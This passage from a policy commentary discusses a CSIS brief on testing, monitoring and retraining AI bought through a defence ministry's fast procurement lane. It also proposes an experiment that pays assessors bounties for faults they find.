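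The proposals for testing after delivery are more detailed. In April 2026 the ministry opened a fast lane for buying software and AI in three months. Large contracts had previously taken six and a half years on average. CSIS proposes requiring evidence in proportion to the risk at each stage of a fast-lane contract. Contracts would also ring-fence money for monitoring and retraining, and state in advance what triggers a decision to retrain and who makes it. CSIS warns that without funding, monitoring becomes a matter of goodwill rather than an obligation.

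To reduce delay, the brief proposes a quicker route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation. New uses or a redesigned model would still need a fuller assessment. Some division like this is probably unavoidable, because vendors update models faster than anyone can fully reassess them. But retraining on familiar data can still make a model worse at tasks it used to do well, and vendors have a strong incentive to call an update routine. The ministry could discourage mislabelling by fully retesting a random fifth of quick-route updates. The brief also proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of models and training data, in case a supplier fails or refuses access. A second team could then test exactly the version that the first assessor approved.

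None of the six recommendations is to pay assessors for the failures they find. The ministry could test this quite cheaply within the new route by paying a flat fee for a randomly chosen half of its assessments and a flat fee plus bounties for the rest. If it planted 20 faults in each of ten systems per group, it could probably detect a rise in the share caught from 60% to 75%, as long as the assessors in each group were fairly similar.
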